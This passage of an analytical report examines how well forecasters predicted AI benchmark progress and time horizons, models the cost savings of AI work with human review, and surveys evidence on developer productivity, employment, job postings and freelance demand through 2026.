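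Three months later, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was making progress. From that estimate, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI's own contribution sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. If the estimate is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92. METR's estimate has a wide range, so the speed-up may have been smaller. But Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027.

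### Surveys of benchmark scores

Forecasters badly underestimated progress in an early organised attempt to predict benchmark scores. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts for MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 50% in 2025, but Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022. Measured in log-odds, progress was almost four times as fast as predicted. Google had trained Minerva further on scientific and mathematical text, had it answer each problem many times, and used the most common answer.

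The AI Digest survey for 2025 went much better:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
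| FrontierMath, difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks, because two-thirds of the respondents answered after OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. Those who answered later forecast much higher scores.

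Some forecasters based their Cybench predictions on their judgment that the tasks were hard, instead of extending the trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, but the companies published them.

Forecasters expected companies to train their models specifically for SWE-bench Verified and thought scores would soon approach 90%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held scores down, citing estimates that 5–10% of tasks were flawed. OpenAI's later audit found more flawed tasks, enough to limit scores to about 84% in practice. The median forecast of 88% was therefore probably higher than any model could reach without memorising answers.

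A smaller group of 12 to 15 forecasters on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* was too optimistic about all three benchmarks for which its forecasts are known. The group predicted 65.7% on FrontierMath, 89.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 1.25 on RE-Bench.

Forecasts for 2026 were mostly too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with three hours and six minutes.

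Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the same panel, also underestimated benchmark progress:

| Benchmark | Todd's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |

Most of the panel expected even less. Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought in percentage points, and overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. He says his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes.

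### Forecasts for the Remote Labor Index

The 2025 survey had no benchmark of paid projects, but AI Digest added the Remote Labor Index for 2026. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* poses the same question for 31 December:

| Best official score | Traders' probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 6% |
| 10–20% | 20% |
| 20–30% | 24% |
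| 30–40% | 18% |
| 40% or more | 33% |

The traders' median forecast is about 30%, close to the 26% predicted by a straight line through the index's published scores and well below the 46% predicted by a straight line through their log-odds. If nobody publishes a better official score by the end of the year, July's 15.8% will stand and the median will have been about twice the result. That would be a poor test of the traders' view of AI, because the market's outcome depends on when evaluators grade new models as well as on what the models can do.

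Traders in the prediction market *In what year will Remote Labor Index automation rate reaches 80%?* give 2027 a 65% probability. The log-odds extrapolation would reach 80% around July 2027, and the straight-line extrapolation would reach it in September 2029. Only seven people have traded in this market, so it adds little evidence to either extrapolation.

### Checkable tests and open-ended work

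The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey cited by Todd, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of the stature of a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize problem. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86.

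Such errors make sense if progress has sped up most in programming and mathematics, as Epoch AI's results suggest. But on SWE-bench Verified, where a program also checks the answers, forecasters predicted higher scores than models achieved.

The record on open-ended work is much thinner, and forecasts have missed in both directions. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the total was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI thinks an outdated starting figure explains part of the miss. Many forecasters also assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. *AI 2027*, however, overestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research. Revenue and research speed depend on many things besides the quality of the models' work, such as prices and adoption, so neither shows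 how well people forecast open-ended benchmarks. The few forecasts for the Remote Labor Index are for dates still in the future.

### Did simple extrapolation do better?

Time-horizon forecasts that extended the recent pace were generally more accurate than those that used the long-run trend or assumed progress would slow. Greenblatt would have done better to keep the 135-day doubling time. Starting from 1.5 hours, a seven-month doubling time gives almost exactly the expert panel's forecast of 3.4 hours. The 131-day doubling time in METR's January update would have given nearly six hours, and Todd forecast six.

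In January, Cotra raised the trend's figure of just under 20 hours to 24, which proved slightly more accurate than extrapolation alone. In March, she used her judgement again and forecast far above METR's eventual figure. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* have come close to METR's figure of 3.6 months, with a median of about 3.9.

Near a benchmark's ceiling, extrapolation did no better than judgement. For SWE-bench Verified in January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues' statistical forecast was 87% and the survey's was 88%. Both were too high, and neither allowed enough for faulty tasks.

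The time horizon cases all depend on the same fast trend having continued, so they aren't independent successes for extrapolation. Someone who extends the recent pace will do well until it changes, and then may be badly wrong. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

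## From benchmark scores to changes in real work

A forecast of a benchmark score is of little use for predicting changes in work unless we also estimate what an employer gains at that score. In *GDPval*'s simple model of this gain, a professional gives the task to an AI, reviews the result, and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough.

### What a success rate is worth

Let M be the cost of running the model, R the cost of the review, H the cost of having a professional do the task, and w the model's chance of success. Then

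expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Suppose the model costs $2 to run (M), the review costs $80 (R) and the professional costs $400 (H). If the model succeeds half the time (w = 0.5), the expected cost is 2 + 80 + 0.5 × 400 = $282, a saving of about 30%. Trying AI first saves money when the expected saving on professional work, w × H, is greater than the cost of the model and the review, M + R. The break-even success rate is therefore 82 / 400, or about 20%.

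OpenAI's averages for GDPval's public tasks are similar, at $361 for the professional and $86 for the review. Its results show how much the review matters:

| Model | Win rate | Human cost divided by model cost | Human cost divided by cost of trying AI once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 5,172 | 0.90 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1,265 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 480 | 1.13 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 474 | 1.18 |

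GPT-5 costs 474 times less than the professional, but trying it first saves only about 15%. Even a model that never failed would only cut the cost to about a quarter, because someone would still spend nearly two hours checking each deliverable. Faster reviews would save much more than cheaper models, because the model already costs so little.

The saving also depends on what counts as success. OpenAI used the win rate, but experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing deliverables bad or catastrophic. An employer who rejected only these would reject about 18% of GPT-5's work (0.61 × 0.29). The expected cost would then be about $151, a saving of 58%.

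Employers can also choose which tasks to give to AI. If a manager can recognise tasks on which the model succeeds 90% of the time, each of those tasks costs $122 in the first example, whatever the model's average score. Giving AI every task is a much harder test, as Fable 5's low success rate and high spending limit on the Remote Labor Index show.

OpenAI also models a professional who keeps asking for new attempts until one succeeds. The expected cost is then (M + R) / w, or $164 in the first example. But this formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. If the model always fails on half of the tasks, a second attempt raises the expected cost from $282 to $323, because the professional pays for another review and still has to do the work.

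### Mistakes that the reviewer misses

The model assumes that reviewers catch every failure, and OpenAI acknowledges that it leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Suppose instead that the reviewer misses one failure in ten, and that each missed failure costs the employer L dollars:

expected cost = M + R + (1 − w) × (0.9 × H + 0.1 × L)

| Cost of a missed failure | Expected cost at 50% success | Break-even success rate |
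|---|---|---|
| $400 | $282 | 20% |
| $2,000 | $362 | 43% |
| $5,000 | $512 | 63% |
| $10,000 | $762 | 77% |

If each missed failure costs $5,000, using a model that succeeds half the time costs more than having the professional do the work. A 50% success rate may therefore be far too low for a tax return, even if it is good enough for a brochure.

Professionals make costly mistakes too, and leaving these out biases the comparison against the AI. If the professional made a $5,000 mistake in 2% of tasks, the human route would cost $500 and the AI route $557, so the gap would be much smaller.

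### Code that passes tests and code that a maintainer would accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) offers direct evidence of how many failures a check can miss in software. It compares SWE-bench Verified's automated tests with the judgement of maintainers, the developers who decide what goes into a project's code. According to The Decoder, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to the projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest.

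The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality and damage to other parts of the program, and in many cases the change had not fixed the original problem. The maintainers also reviewed repairs written by people, which let METR adjust for inconsistency in their decisions. According to daily.dev, the share they would accept was on average 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests.

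In the cost model, halving the success rate more than halves the benefit. With the same costs of $2, $80 and $400, a 60% success rate saves $158 per task, while a 30% rate saves only $38. An employer who relied on a test result of 60% when the rate in real work was 30% would expect about four times the real saving.

The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a maintainer's comments. METR therefore does not conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Weaker evidence also suggests that maintainers' acceptance rose more slowly than the test scores. If so, a forecaster who simply halved future scores would still be too optimistic.

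### Timing people with and without AI

In a trial from early 2025, METR let experienced developers choose tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The result was surprising at the time, but the AI tools used in the trial are now nearly two years old.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) gives the results:

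| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Original developers who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The later estimates probably understate how much time AI saves. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others refused to take part. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. If AI saves 10% of the time on eight equally long tasks and 90% on two others, the average saving is 26%, but a trial that leaves out those two tasks will measure 10%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made working without AI even less attractive. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so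 nobody could say exactly how long a task had taken.

METR's latest design avoids much of this by giving everyone the same task and some form of AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

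On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed almost four times as many projects as Opus 4.6, although part of that gain may come from a better setup. The pilot suggests that the amount of work agents finish alone can rise a lot while the speed of people who work with them rises less. But the pilot covers one research task and has no group working without AI, so it can't show how much either model helps in total.

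Speedups on a task can also overstate the gain in value. In a study of coding transcripts, METR (2026) treats the time saved on AI-assisted tasks as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain, partly because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. If a developer builds a dashboard in one hour instead of ten but would never have spent ten hours on it, most of the nine hours weren't really saved. For this reason, METR (2026) asked about gains in speed and value separately in its May survey of AI use.

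### Why high scores can go with small economic effects

Hong and colleagues describe a "productivity paradox", in which models beat one benchmark after another while the economic effects grow more slowly. At least four explanations are plausible, and more than one can be true.

**Tests miss the hard parts of the work.** The maintainers' rejections are good evidence for this in software, and METR's finding that models do worse on tasks requiring judgement also supports it. Newsroom America adds that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where success is slow to confirm. If this explanation is right, even a model with a perfect score on today's tests would be unable to do much of the work.

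**Most AI work falls just short of acceptance.** Hong and colleagues favour this explanation for the results in the Epoch Automation Reports. They expect a much larger economic effect as AI's work becomes acceptable on more tasks, as it already has for part of Epoch's chart-making. Evidence from one small research group can't show how many tasks elsewhere are close to that point. GDPval suggests that many are past it, since experts considered a large share of GPT-5's work usable even when they ranked it below a human's.

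**Firms adopt slowly.** *GDPval* points out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread because businesses had to change their procedures and governments their rules. But slow adoption explains little of the gap in software, where developers took up agents so quickly that METR struggled to find people willing to work without them. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of models, the tokens used in agents' tool calls grew about 200-fold between September 2025 and September 2026. These customers had already chosen to use AI, however, so this growth isn't evidence about hospitals or law firms that haven't, where slow adoption is a more plausible explanation.

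**Jobs are more than bundles of tasks.** OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) argues that AI could do many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation. Customers may want to deal with a person, or an institution may need someone to be accountable. Lower prices can also increase demand. If AI halves the hours each project takes and clients order twice as many projects, total hours stay the same. Jobs may also change. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) finds that people use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, and that some of these tasks become a regular part of their work. OpenAI has an interest in a reassuring account of AI and jobs, but the argument about demand is standard economics.

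A job's remaining tasks can also limit the benefit of speeding up one of them. Thomas Kwa, in a July note for METR (2026), models a researcher who divides time between coding and everything else:

total gain = [b × g^(s − 1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(s − 1))

Here b is the share of time spent on coding before AI, g is the speed-up in coding, and s measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work. Suppose a researcher spends a third of their time coding and AI makes coding eight times faster.

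| How well extra code replaces other work | s | Gain in total output |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 1.4-fold |
| Poorly | 0.5 | 1.6-fold |
| Moderately | 1 | 2-fold |

(The formula doesn't work at s = 1, but as s approaches 1 the gain approaches g^b, which is 8^(1/3), or 2.) Kwa applied the model to Anthropic, which had reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He concluded that coding agents had plausibly more than doubled its researchers' output, but that the gain was far less than eightfold.

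For software, the evidence best supports a mixture of two explanations, that benchmarks don't measure some aspects of quality and that the rest of the job contains bottlenecks. There is much less evidence for other fields, because few studies have followed AI-made work from the benchmark to the workplace.

### Employment and job postings in 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks employment using records from the payroll company ADP. Its sample contains 25,000 US firms, which employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. The Lab ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, then compares their employment growth up to April 2026.

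| Workers | Most exposed occupations | Least exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | 1.1% growth per year | 2.0% growth per year |
| Ages 22 to 25 | 3.8% decline per year | 2.0% growth per year |

Over nearly three and a half years, the rates for young workers add up to a fall of about 12% in the most exposed occupations and a rise of about 7% in the least exposed. The decline was also greater where people mostly delegate whole tasks to AI, but the Lab found no clear pattern where people mostly work alongside it.

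This fits the idea that AI replaces junior work first, but the comparison isn't an experiment. The sample leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period, and workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of it. Other researchers disagree about the cause. One study that the Lab cites attributes the drop in junior hiring to remote work. Another found the same age pattern in Denmark, but the pattern was unrelated to whether firms encouraged staff to use AI.

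The Lab also tracks 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the whole US economy. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of this, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of the two was the growing share of income that goes to owners of capital, but that share was rising long before ChatGPT. Growth in total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently the economy turns labour and capital into output, was in line with recent years.

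Agents are newer than chatbots, so their effects may only be starting to appear. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) combines OpenRouter's data on agent use with 34.8 million job postings from 1,784 listed US companies. It classes a company as highly exposed to agents if its shares tend to beat the market in weeks when agent use grows unusually fast.

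Companies one standard deviation more exposed had 2.1% lower growth in job postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine months. The researchers then compared companies before and after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 in September 2025. More and less exposed companies had similar trends in job postings before the release, but over the next six months growth was 4.7% lower for each standard deviation of exposure. Nearly all of the difference came from non-senior jobs. Advertised wages did not fall.

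The companies followed similar paths before the release, so the result is less likely to reflect an older difference between them. It still assumes that they would have stayed similar without Claude Code 2.0. Share prices also reflect investors' beliefs, which may be wrong or may concern something other than agents. Makers of consumer durables had the highest average exposure and the health industry showed the largest effect, but neither is an obvious heavy user of agents. The study also does not estimate total job losses, because it compares listed companies with one another, and a job posting that one company withdraws may reappear at another.

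### The freelance market

Freelance marketplaces should react sooner than payrolls, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer doesn't post the job. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the job categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT's release. Freelancers' education, job history and ratings became 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful, so clients seem to have cared less about skill and more about price.

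Simple counts of postings show much bigger falls. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) cites the data company Vollna, which found fewer Upwork postings in 11 of 12 categories in 2025. Postings fell by 32% for writing, 27% for IT and networking, and 20% for translation. Entry-level postings fell by another 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. These counts have no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of a weak market or of clients moving to other sites. But Upwork's managers have said that AI is reducing contracts worth $500 or less.

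*Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI and Upwork, finds that freelance projects involving AI have larger budgets. According to Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026), fixed-price budgets for these projects were about 52% higher than for other work posted in the same subcategory and month. Posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher, but hourly contracts involved about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. The larger budgets therefore seem to reflect bigger projects more than better pay. The study can't show that AI caused the difference, because clients who ask for AI may have had more ambitious projects to begin with.

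### Has a work benchmark predicted any of this?

None of these labour-market studies uses a work benchmark as a predictor. Stanford's exposure scores estimate which tasks a language model could speed up in principle, without grading any model's work. Borri and colleagues found that such scores, including one based on how people use Claude, were poor predictors of which companies would post fewer jobs. In Stanford's data, however, young workers' employment trends do differ between occupations with high and low exposure scores, so this kind of score may work better for comparing occupations than for comparing companies.

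The Remote Labor Index would have been a poor guide to freelance demand in 2025. Its top score was 2.5%, yet postings were falling in most categories. One reason is that the index leaves out writing, which had the largest reported fall. Another is that AI can reduce demand without completing whole projects. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a product description or fix a small fault on a website may never post the job.

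A proper test would check whether scores published on one date predict later changes in demand better than existing trends do. GDPval reports win rates for each of its 44 occupations, so a researcher could compare the 2025 rates with job postings in 2026. With only 44 occupations, though, a correlation would have to be about 0.3 or stronger to be distinguishable from chance. Each win rate is also based on five public tasks, so its standard error could be as high as 22 percentage points. If only about a third of the variation in win rates between occupations is real, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as about 0.24, and the test would probably miss it.

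The Remote Labor Index would be easy to match with Upwork's data because it uses the same categories, but Fable 5 averaged fewer than two successes per category. Useful scores by category would require several hundred more projects.

Researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as a successful prediction. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of generative AI and creative contracts on Upwork was 90% higher than a year earlier, while the average contract was worth 13% less, according to Huxiu. Total spending on them therefore rose by about 65%. Researchers who had predicted that demand would fall wherever AI does well would have to count this as a failed prediction, even if better AI caused the growth.
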